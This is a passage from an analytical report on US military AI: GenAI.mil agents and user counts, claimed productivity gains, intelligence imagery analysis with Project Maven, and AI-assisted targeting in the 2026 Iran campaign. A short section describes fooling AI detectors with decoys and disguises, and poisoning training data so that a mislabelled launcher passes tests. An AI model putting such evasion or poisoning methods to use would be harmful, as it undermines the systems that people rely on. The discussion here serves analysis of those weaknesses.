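Since March 2026, staff have also been able to build agents on GenAI.mil, which are assistants that carry out a task in several steps. Someone who prepares the same summary every Friday can describe the job once, in ordinary language, and attach the relevant files. The agent then gathers the material and writes the summary whenever someone runs it. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Designer’ Tool on GenAI.mil Platform to Expand AI Access* (2026) reports that users need no coding skills and can share what they build. The department also supplied eight ready-made agents for jobs such as summarising meetings, building budgets and checking proposals against the national defence strategy, according to *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

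An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that staff had built more than 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool appeared, and had run them in 1.1 million sessions. A session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average agent had run about 11 times. Popular agents may account for thousands of sessions each, so many of the others had probably run only once or twice.

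The official also gave a current rate of about 180,000 sessions a week, but 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks averages more than 220,000. If both numbers are right, use of the agents was already falling from an early peak. The platform had about 1.2 million users at the time, so at most 15% of them ran an agent in a typical week, and fewer if some people ran several. In July officials still cited "more than 100,000" agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Either few people had built new ones since April or officials were repeating an old count.

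Running an agent also costs more than answering a single question, since the agent may call the model many times for one task. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department lacked the computing capacity to put AI into everything, according to Harper. He wanted models of the right size for each job.

### What staff use it for

Most of the uses that personnel described to DefenseScoop soon after the launch were administrative, including emails, memos, performance reviews, written orders and award packages. BGR also lists slides. An infantry corporal wrote standard operating procedures for his company by drafting an outline, telling the model what to include and proofreading the result. He said the model's output included points he had not considered.

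Much of this is personnel work. Performance reviews and awards affect promotions, and Staff Sgt. Star helps determine how an application to join the Army proceeds. There is less evidence on finance, mainly the ready-made budget agent, which supplements older software like the transaction-matching software GAO described. DefenseScoop (2026) published a photograph of a staff sergeant at Fort Hood, Texas, who uses generative AI to support contract work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Stanley has also mentioned a pilot project to speed up defence contracting.

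Before new software can run on a Pentagon network, officials must grant it an "authority to operate", which requires long documents on its security. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing agents that would write parts of these documents. Vincent writes that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon lets staff set up reusable assistants for routine jobs such as filling in travel forms.

Congress also creates a lot of paperwork for the department. It required about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

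Staff shortages have added to the pressure. Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department had lost some very good people through a resignation programme and the war with Iran had created more work for those who remained. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes him saying leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil.

The British procurement software that Shephard described is a comparable example from outside the United States. It is narrower than a general chatbot for the whole workforce, and Shephard gave no user numbers to compare with the American ones.

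### Counting the users

According to DefenseScoop, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million personnel were using GenAI.mil. Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) called the same 1.5 million "daily users".

The department has a workforce of about three million, so 1.5 million daily users would mean that half of it opened the platform every day, including sailors at sea and mechanics in hangars. If 1.5 million is a running total, half the workforce has opened the platform at least once since December, perhaps only because Hegseth told them to. Later evidence supports the running total. Harper reports that in September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI "pretty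 much every day". Daily use is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds while the total number of users was rising.

The newest figure came a day after Mazol spoke, when Stanley gave a weekly number, which Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, put at over two million and MeriTalk at "up to 2 million". That is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform, which is impossible if both figures were current and counted individual people. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number at the start of July, and ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted new users since. Stanley may also have been counting something other than individual people, such as log-ins.

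SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* cites another count, 1.3 million personnel, from a department announcement in the spring.

| Date | Number | What the source counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department | DefenseScoop |
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date | DefenseScoop |
| April 2026 | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
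| Spring 2026 | 1.3 million | Personnel | SOAA |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | Personnel | DefenseScoop |
| 15 June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" | Constantin |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used" it | Harper |
| 22 September 2026 | About 500,000 | "Power users", almost daily | Harper |
| 23 September 2026 | About 2 million or more | Users in one week | MeriTalk, Graham |

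The 500,000 figure is the most informative about regular use, although it is an official's estimate and Mazol did not define "power user" precisely. It is about 17% of the workforce. The figure of three million in headlines, such as *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), is the number of people with access, whether or not they have ever logged in.

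Activity figures also suggest that many early users sent only a handful of prompts. Particle.news reports about 40 million prompts from 1.2 million users between December and the launch of the agents in March. That is an average of about 33 each, or two or three a week, and heavy users must have sent far more than that.

Sources also disagree about the starting figure of 80,000. Michael gave it for December 2025, but Mazol gave it for the beginning of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier. Rogelberg describes the 80,000 as users of commercial tools, while Mazol associated them with models that the department had built itself. Some personnel had also been using public chatbots for their paperwork before GenAI.mil existed. Use has grown since December, but part of the growth comes from people who moved from one tool to another. The percentage also depends on the size of the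 workforce. Rogelberg puts it at 3.5 million rather than three million, which would mean that 43% had used the platform in June rather than half.

### Two hundred hours cut to five

The best-known productivity claim comes from Michael, who said that staff could load their papers into the platform and have it draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. In the remark that Rogelberg quotes, he did not name a report or explain how the hours were measured, so the claim sounds more like an illustration than a result.

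Five hours is very little time for checking. If a report contains 300 factual statements, five hours allows one minute for each, with no time left for prompts, editing or approval. If a careful check takes five minutes per statement, checking alone takes 25 hours. That would still save 175 of the original 200 hours, but only if the model did all the other work. Much of the effort in an official report may also go into collecting figures from other offices and getting them to agree on the wording, which a faster first draft does not eliminate.

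The savings on these reports would be small for the department as a whole. If each of the 1,400 reports took 195 fewer hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 140 full-time staff. If 500,000 regular users each saved ten minutes a day, 220 days a year, they would save more than 18 million hours. The case for office AI therefore depends on small savings on ordinary emails and forms, where nobody is likely to record the time.

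Glassman's evidence is an anecdote about quality. He told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress, and about a week later they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". He did not identify the report, and the team was judging its own work. He also told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers. That is a fair point about the total effect, but the department could still test particular tasks. It could give the same assignment to two similar teams, only one of them with the chatbot, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which team had used it.

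Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, has given narrower figures. He said in November 2026 that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. He said another agent, for officials working on the football World Cup, had cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These claims are easier to believe than Michael's because they concern specific, repetitive jobs. However, Hetrick's team built both agents, and MeriTalk's account does not compare error rates before and after.

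Independent observers are more cautious. Purtilo, a computer scientist, told ClearanceJobs (2025) that failing to study the platform's effects in detail would be a missed opportunity. Rogelberg considers the quality of the work unproven. She cites analysts of private companies who found that AI saves workers up to an hour a day but has raised productivity little or not at all. They attributed this to low adoption. Although these findings come from other workplaces, they show that saving workers time may not increase output.

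Unnoticed errors can also cancel out the time saved. Suppose a memo takes an hour to write without a chatbot and 20 minutes with one, including a quick check. If an unnoticed error takes eight hours to fix, the 40-minute saving disappears once about one memo in 12 contains such an error. Staff who already write such memos well are more likely to notice the error, which fits the prediction in the title of Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that the platform will make the best personnel better and the worst ones worse.

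### Complaints, errors and training

Early users disagreed about the platform's quality. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that Gemini was among the best models the department had supplied, perhaps the best. A defence official said colleagues were furious that GenAI.mil offered less than NIPRGPT, which it was replacing. Another complaint was that the department was locking itself into a set of separate commercial products. Two more models arrived in August, which reduced the department's dependence on Google, but staff still choose among commercial products that the department does not control.

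A military reservist had the platform produce 60-day training plans and found them acceptable, though they lacked standard military terms and contained some "AI slop" (low-quality generic text). Invented facts are harder to spot than these faults because the model writes them as fluently as true ones. Several users also worried about who could see their prompts and whether the companies would train future models on them.

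Many of the complaints were about training. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said he had received none and decided not to use the platform until the department explained which tasks it was for. An official Department of Defense page points to online training and says the tool displays a reminder to double-check everything. But Particle.news reported that only about 26,000 employees had completed AI training by the time the first agents appeared, about 2% of the platform's users at that point. In July the Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, still considered training the key to wider use. He said in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* that some Marines simply start using the platform while others are very hesitant.

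The office that oversees responsible AI use across the department has been too understaffed to help much. GAO found that it had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the office was busy writing guidance on generative AI.

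Some office documents affect people's safety. Personnel asked DefenseScoop whether they should use the platform for the risk assessment that precedes a day on the rifle range, or for the weather analysis before a drone flight. They also asked who would be to blame if nobody noticed a mistake by the model and someone was hurt. The department did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions.

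## Intelligence analysis: imagery, translation and summaries

Before intelligence analysts can write a report, someone has to watch the drone video, study the satellite pictures or listen to the intercepted calls. Armed forces collect far more of this material than their analysts can review. In 2017 Lieutenant General John Shanahan, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said analysts were staring at drone video for six to 11 hours at a time, as AIwire (2017) reported. He compared their work to that of photographic interpreters in the Second World War.

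Satellites add to the backlog. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* At 220 working days a year, keeping up would take about 18,700 analysts on duty every day. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, has about 16,000 staff, according to *Transforming Terrain* (2024), a Council on Foreign Relations conversation with Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress that the volume of data reaching NGA will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026).

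### From picture to report

The process begins with collection, when NGA staff decide which places the satellites should photograph and when. Drones and other aircraft add video.

Developers train a launcher detector, like the submarine detector mentioned earlier, on labelled images. Analysts supply the labels by drawing a box around each launcher in old images and recording what it is. Developers then test the model on labelled images kept out of training. The examples need to include launchers from different angles and in different seasons, as well as many scenes with no launcher.

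Labelling is expensive and takes experienced staff away from analysis. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes plans for a labelling effort worth more than $700 million, almost as much as the world had spent on data labelling in a single year shortly before. Whitworth raised the possibility that analysts might spend 15% of their day on labelling, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Analysts already record what they find as "structured observations", and NGA is working on converting these into labels a model can use.

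The trained model examines new images and marks possible objects. Engineers call this step inference and each mark a detection. Each detection comes with a confidence score, like the 0.87 for the launcher in the invented air strike. The score ranks detections by how well they match what the model learned from its training images. A score of 0.87 doesn't necessarily mean an 87% chance of a launcher, and scores become less reliable in conditions the training images did not cover.

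The objects are also tiny. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that they take up 0.00002% of the field of view, but in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, he gave 0.02%, which is 1,000 times larger. In a satellite scene of 150 square kilometres, the first figure is 30 square metres, about the size of a large truck, and the second is 30,000 square metres, about four football pitches. The first is more plausible for a single vehicle, though Whitworth said he had deliberately blurred the numbers.

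An analyst then checks the detection against older pictures of the same place, looks for radar images or radio intercepts that support the label, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. In her report, she states what the object is, how confident she is and what its presence may mean. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp described the same division of labour in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), with software handling volume, speed and pattern recognition, and people working out what a finding means. The analyst's observations also go back into NGA's AI systems to improve later analysis, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*.

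### Checking 293 images instead of 10,000

Suppose analysts receive 10,000 images, of which 100 show a launcher. A detector flags 95 of those 100, along with 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. The analysts therefore check 293 images instead of 10,000. At two minutes per image, that takes less than ten hours instead of 333.

About two-thirds of the alerts are false, but dismissing each one takes only two minutes. The more serious problem is that five of the 9,707 images nobody opens show launchers. Spot checks are unlikely to find them. Examining 500 randomly chosen unflagged images would take the analysts longer than checking all the alerts, and they would still have a 77% chance of missing all five.

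Whether this is a good result depends on what the analysts would do without the detector. If they had time for only 293 images and chose them at random, they would come across about three launchers. With the detector they come across 95, which is why an overloaded intelligence service would want one. But suppose they previously looked at every image and recognised 84 of the 100 launchers. If they recognise the same share of the 95 that the detector flags, they will find about 80, slightly fewer than before, with 97% less work.

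A lower alert threshold would reduce the number of launchers missed. The system might then flag 99 of the 100 launchers and 8% of the other images. Analysts would have to check 891 images, still less than a tenth of the original set.

The missed launchers are unlikely to be random. A launcher under netting at the edge of a wood is harder to detect than one on an open road, and its crew may have put it there for that reason. A second photograph the next day may not help if the launcher is still under the net, but a different kind of sensor might. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looks for several sources that point to the same identification. NGA was then running at least three tests of "multimodal" models, which can combine images with text.

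Retraining the detector on the analysts' labels may not fix the problem either. If the analysts label only the images that the detector flagged, the launchers it missed under netting never become training examples.

### Project Maven

The best-known military use of this process is Project Maven, which grew out of a demonstration arranged by Colonel Drew Cukor of the US Marine Corps. One of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

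US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first task of helping analysts with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The team was to organise data labelling, find enough computing power and add its software to existing systems in 90-day sprints. According to Live Science's *Google Wants to Make Military Spy Drones Even Smarter*, the first goal was to detect 38 classes of objects that often appear in such video.

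The team fielded its first algorithm in December 2017. Manson's book places this in Somalia, but Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm went to the Middle East to analyze video from ScanEagle drones. The special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom nobody watching the video had noticed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, as in the launcher example.

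In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, although many potential users were still reluctant. The team had also begun to analyse text, photographs and footage from security cameras and balloons. After its employees protested, Google decided that year not to renew its contract to supply algorithms. The contract ended in 2019, but the military kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan, maintained by another company, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, meanwhile built the display that became the Maven Smart System. The Maven team also began training models on satellite images, partly because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones.

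GAO found in 2022 that most of the Pentagon's AI for warfighting, a category that includes intelligence analysis, was still in development. That year the Pentagon divided Maven between NGA and the Chief Digital and AI Office. NGA received the imagery work, including the computer-vision models, and formally took it over in January 2023. The Chief Digital and AI Office handled the text functions and paid for the Maven Smart System's licences.

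In January 2025 Trey Treadwell, an NGA official, said the agency had begun significantly integrating Maven into its own systems only months earlier, although the regional military commands had already adopted it widely. Poulson's *The next year of AI target analysis* reports that one reason Treadwell gave was that the original system ran on the Pentagon's secret-level network. NGA's main system for managing imagery work, ASPEN, was still "only partially based on AI" that May, according to Defense One (2025).

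In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to take over all oversight of the Maven Smart System. In April Bredenkamp told Congress that NGA analysts were using Maven's computer vision to detect objects and decide what to examine first. The agency also buys analysis from companies through programmes such as Luno. Sandra Auchter, its head of commercial operations, said in May 2026 that 85% to 90% of the contracts awarded under Luno used some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

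### Accuracy, speed and secrecy

In tests involving the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and the corps's human analysts 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg. This is the most useful public comparison of Maven with human analysts, but the percentages don't measure how many false alerts Maven raised. The military normally uses Maven to help analysts, and the percentages don't measure how well analysts perform with that help.

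In an earlier estimate, an NGA manager said algorithms that the agency had bought from a commercial imagery platform were about 70% accurate, according to Maxar's *How we use machine learning for targeted location monitoring*. He called that "pretty good" but not authoritative enough for government work.

NGA now says Maven's successes include improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figures. This claim and the test results could both be accurate, because the models may have improved and the tasks may differ. A model might outperform tired analysts at counting aircraft on a runway but do worse than them at finding launchers in a forest.

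Most of the other published figures concern speed and volume. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said NGA received millions of detections a day and the delay in producing them had improved by 80% in a year. He also said Maven had 20,000 active users, working through more than 35 tools.

Faster detection does not shorten the analysts' review. If two million detections a day each needed one minute of checking, the work would take more than 4,000 analysts a full shift every day. Whitworth said that NGA also uses AI to help sift through the detections. This is probably unavoidable at such volumes, but it adds a second stage at which AI can filter out a real launcher before a person sees it.

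Combining sources on one screen may save analysts as much time as automatic object detection. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. This was his recollection, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, halving collection time would let analysts spend about half their time on analysis. An analyst could therefore find Maven very useful even if its computer vision was mediocre.

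By May 2025, NGA had accredited its first two models as meeting its standards, one used in Maven and the other developed elsewhere in the intelligence community. Whitworth announced this without giving error rates for either. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that NGA has since invited companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation process.

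Maven's budget is classified, and for years the project has been exempt from requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, according to Kraus. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that a detector missed launchers under a particular type of netting would buy more of it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking NGA's claim to match human performance or learning whether the model's errors are concentrated in certain places.

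Claims about lives saved are even harder to test. During the US withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved, and a member of its team later argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone video sooner. Software might have detected people the crew overlooked, but that would not by itself have shown who they were. Whitworth has said that telling combatants from non-combatants requires several layers of data.

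### Transcribing, translating and summarising

Speech-recognition software transcribes an intercepted phone call in its original language, and a translation model translates the transcript into the analyst's language. Search software or an LLM can then pick out the calls that mention a certain place, person or weapon, and an LLM can condense hundreds of them into a page. An analyst who doubts a passage can check it against the recording if she or a colleague speaks the language.

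Errors can build up when software transcribes, translates and then summarizes a call. Suppose a caller on a bad line says "Don't bring the truck to the bridge", and the speech-recognition software misses the first word. The translation model accurately translates the incomplete sentence, and the LLM writes in its summary that a truck is going to the bridge. All three texts are fluent, so nothing in them suggests that a word is missing. If each step preserved the meaning of 95% of calls, and the errors were independent, only about 86% would come through all three intact.

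The Associated Press documented errors of this kind in its 2025 investigation of the Israeli military's use of commercial AI. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. The military could then compare the results with its own targeting systems.

In one case, the software confused two meanings of an Arabic word that can refer to a payment or to the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The people checking the translation missed the mistake at first. An officer who caught it by chance said that people talking about payments could otherwise have ended up on target lists. He also described a spreadsheet titled "finals", which appeared as incriminating evidence in several people's files but was a list of students taking an exam.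 These examples don't establish how often human checkers miss such mistakes.

NGA has published results for simpler text. Its Maritime Safety Office uses the S-MAPS program to sort 1,100 automated messages a day. Whitworth said the program had cut processing and preparation time by about 65% compared with earlier manual methods, and that staff made 35% fewer data-entry errors. Another program, A2SoN, collects text and images about ports and has cut data preparation time by 90%. Notices about ports and shipping are much easier to process than muffled conversations in dialect, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI handles intercepted calls.

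Maven now also includes LLMs. One of the tools CSIS describes lets users analyse documents they upload. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that LLMs can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and identify patterns over time. An LLM might find, for example, that trucks visit the same warehouse every Tuesday. If the detector has mistaken buses for military trucks, however, the LLM will present regular bus trips as military movements.

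The Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces, is building ChatDIA, a gateway to AI models. Describing the agency's plans, Major General Robert Kinney said its analysts would one day be able to build their own agents, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*.

Summaries carry a further risk because analysts rely on one another's work. Suppose an LLM summarises 40 reports, one of which states that a brigade may have moved north, and the summary omits the "may". An analyst repeats the claim in her own report. A week later, a second analyst finds the summary and her report and treats them as two confirmations, although both are based on the same uncertain sentence. Intelligence services had this problem, known as circular reporting, long before AI, but LLMs make it much quicker to produce such summaries. Links to the original reports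 would let the second analyst discover the mistake if he had time to check them.

### Unfamiliar terrain, decoys and cardboard boxes

Maven's training images came mainly from deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Suppose the detector in the launcher example moves from a desert to a forest, where it flags only 60 of the 100 launchers and 5% of the other images. Analysts then have 555 images to check instead of 293. They will probably notice the extra false alerts, but they won't see that missed launchers have risen from five to 40.

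A spot check is more useful here. A random sample of 500 unflagged images would have an 89% chance of including at least one of the 40 missed launchers, compared with 23% for the five missed in the desert. The check would still find very few of the 40, but it would show analysts that the detector was failing.

Engineers can retrain a model with local images. NGA has tested a system called GAMBLER in military exercises, including one in Germany, and Whitworth said it could train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. Someone still has to collect and label the images, and such a tight schedule leaves little time for testing. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the manager of an Army AI project, who said in 2024 that its data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. A Navy official said the service was capturing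 only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced.

Clouds hide the ground from ordinary cameras, and rain, dust and smoke obscure it from drones. Radar works through cloud, but a radar image looks so different from a photograph that a model needs separate training to interpret it.

Enemies also try to cause errors. Russian and Ukrainian forces use smokescreens and heat-masking cloaks to hide real soldiers and equipment from detectors. They use inflatable or plywood weapons and fake bunkers to produce false detections. A false alert caused by a good decoy is worse than an ordinary one because the decoy may also deceive the analyst.

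Steckler recounts how US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A human guard would probably find a moving box more suspicious than a walking soldier, but a detector trained on pictures of people may not flag the box. Developers could add boxes to the training images, but soldiers could then switch to another disguise, such as barrels.

China is reportedly training its soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes exploiting weaknesses in algorithms and corrupting an enemy's data. Corrupted training data could be harder to discover than physical deception, such as a decoy. If someone mislabelled a certain type of launcher as a fuel truck in both the training and test images, the model could pass its tests and still misidentify that launcher in the field.

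## Targeting support: from detected object to approved strike

Before a confirmed sighting of a launcher can lead to an approved strike, someone has to decide whether destroying the launcher would help the operation, whether the attack would be lawful and which weapon to use. Targeting software can help with these decisions.

### From sighting to order

Planners choose deliberate targets, such as a headquarters, days or even years in advance. Dynamic targets, such as a launcher that has just driven into a wood, appear during the fighting. For deliberate targets, the US military draws on the Defense Intelligence Agency's database. It contains thousands of locations, and a particular office must keep each entry up to date, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

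Deliberate and dynamic targets go through roughly the same steps, although staff may have months to consider a deliberate target, such as a headquarters, and only minutes to consider a dynamic one, such as a launcher.

| Step | What software can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Adds a detection or database entry to a list of proposed targets | A targeting specialist decides whether it belongs there |
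| Vetting | Gathers recent images and reports about the site | An analyst confirms what the object is and whether the information is current |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | Maps nearby homes, schools and hospitals | A lawyer judges whether the attack is lawful, and other specialists may suggest a safer way to carry it out |
| Ranking | Sorts targets by importance and urgency | Planners set the priorities and can change the order |
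| Weapon pairing | Compares aircraft and missiles by distance, time and fuel | An officer chooses one |
| Approval | Presents the file and passes on the order | A commander approves or rejects the strike |
| Assessment | Compares images from before and after the strike | An analyst decides whether it worked |

In the United States a three-star commander usually gives the approval, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.

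A ranking can look more objective than it is, because the software calculates it from values that people chose. Suppose planners give the launcher a value of 9 and a command bunker a value of 6, and the software multiplies each value by the chance that the target will still be there when a weapon arrives. The launcher has a 50% chance of still being there, so it scores 4.5. The bunker cannot move, so it scores 6 and ranks first. If the planners had valued the launcher at 13, it would have scored 6.5 and ranked above the bunker.

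Pairing a target with a weapon also involves judgement. A missile might reach the launcher in six minutes, while a fighter with a much smaller bomb might need 20 minutes. Software set to prioritise speed will recommend the missile. An officer who notices a farmhouse nearby may prefer the fighter and accept that the launcher could escape.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for Project Maven. According to CSIS, computer vision puts a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone images. The user then selects the target, compares the aircraft and missiles within reach, orders a strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. In 2024, US Central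 Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources through Maven.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. This is better evidence of Maven's speed than of the quality of the decisions, because choosing the wrong target in an exercise doesn't kill anyone.

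By September 2026 all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, were using Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The Joint Staff, parts of the intelligence community and some NATO allies also use it. Five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the Israeli military also uses Maven, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

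The number of individual users is less certain. Whitworth counted 20,000 active users in May 2025. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 about a year later, but it extrapolated that figure from a claim by Palantir, the vendor, that the number of users doubles every six months.

Palantir added LLMs to Maven through a partnership with Anthropic that was announced in November 2024 and brought Claude to classified networks. Users can ask about the battlefield in ordinary language, have the model summarise reports or draft possible courses of action, and build assistants for recurring jobs. Another function helps officials work out which intelligence they may share with allies. An NGA official told Manson, whose book CSIS cites, that LLMs had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

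Maven still relied on Claude when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He said connecting another company's model to classified systems took a lot of work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would be available in Maven.

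The Pentagon is also extending Maven well beyond targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. In September Stanley said the department was working to add data on supply chains, the readiness and location of forces, and budgets. The war with Iran had shown that commanders needed to plan operations using a 90-day picture of their munitions stocks. With that picture, a planner could see, for example, that a proposed week of strikes would use up a type of missile that would take months to replace.

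### How many targets a day in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran that the US military called Operation Epic Fury. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. People familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

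*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for AI. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that people had compiled the lists of fixed sites in Iran over decades. The two accounts are compatible if many of Maven's "suggestions" were selections from an existing list, such as a naval base that people had already identified.

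Officials have given very different figures for the pace of targeting. Steckler cites an NGA official who said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude had raised it to 5,000. Stanley said in remarks reported by AFCEA that the military was "executing more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days", but 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day.

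Reports from different stages of the war explain most of the gap:

| Period | US targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First four days | Nearly 2,000 | About 500 |
| First 12 days, to 11 March | 5,500 | About 458 |
| After three weeks | No total given | 300 to 500 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 342 |

The four-day total comes from Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, and the range of 300 to 500 is a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The US military passed 1,000 on the first day, for which it had prepared a long list, and then slowed down. Stanley may have meant that day when he said "more than 1,000 a day".

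The figure of 5,000 describes how many targets staff could process, not how many they attacked. Processing may include targets that a reviewer rejects or that planners save for later. A strike also requires an aircraft or missile, and faster software does not produce more of either. The official's estimate and the White House's total of 13,000 could therefore both be accurate. But the estimate comes from a single unnamed official, and the campaign never came close to testing it.

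Confusion also arises because one target may need several strikes. By 11 March, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or about 1.8 per target. If the American ratio was similar, 13,000 targets would have required about 23,000 strikes, an average of roughly 600 a day, which is still well below 1,000.

Stanley compared the campaign with the 13 or 14 targets a day that an Army school teaches a single fire support cell to handle. The campaign's average of 342 a day is about 25 times as many, but it includes targets handled by aircraft, ships and other forces, so the comparison exaggerates the software's effect. CSIS makes a more relevant comparison, claiming that the first day's total was ten times what would have been possible before Maven, but it does not say how much of the increase came from the software and how much from years of preparation.

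Israel's 2023 campaign in Gaza reached a similar pace. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calculated that Israel struck about 478 targets a day in the first 23 days. Israel reportedly also used AI, so the figure doesn't show what an air force could manage without it.

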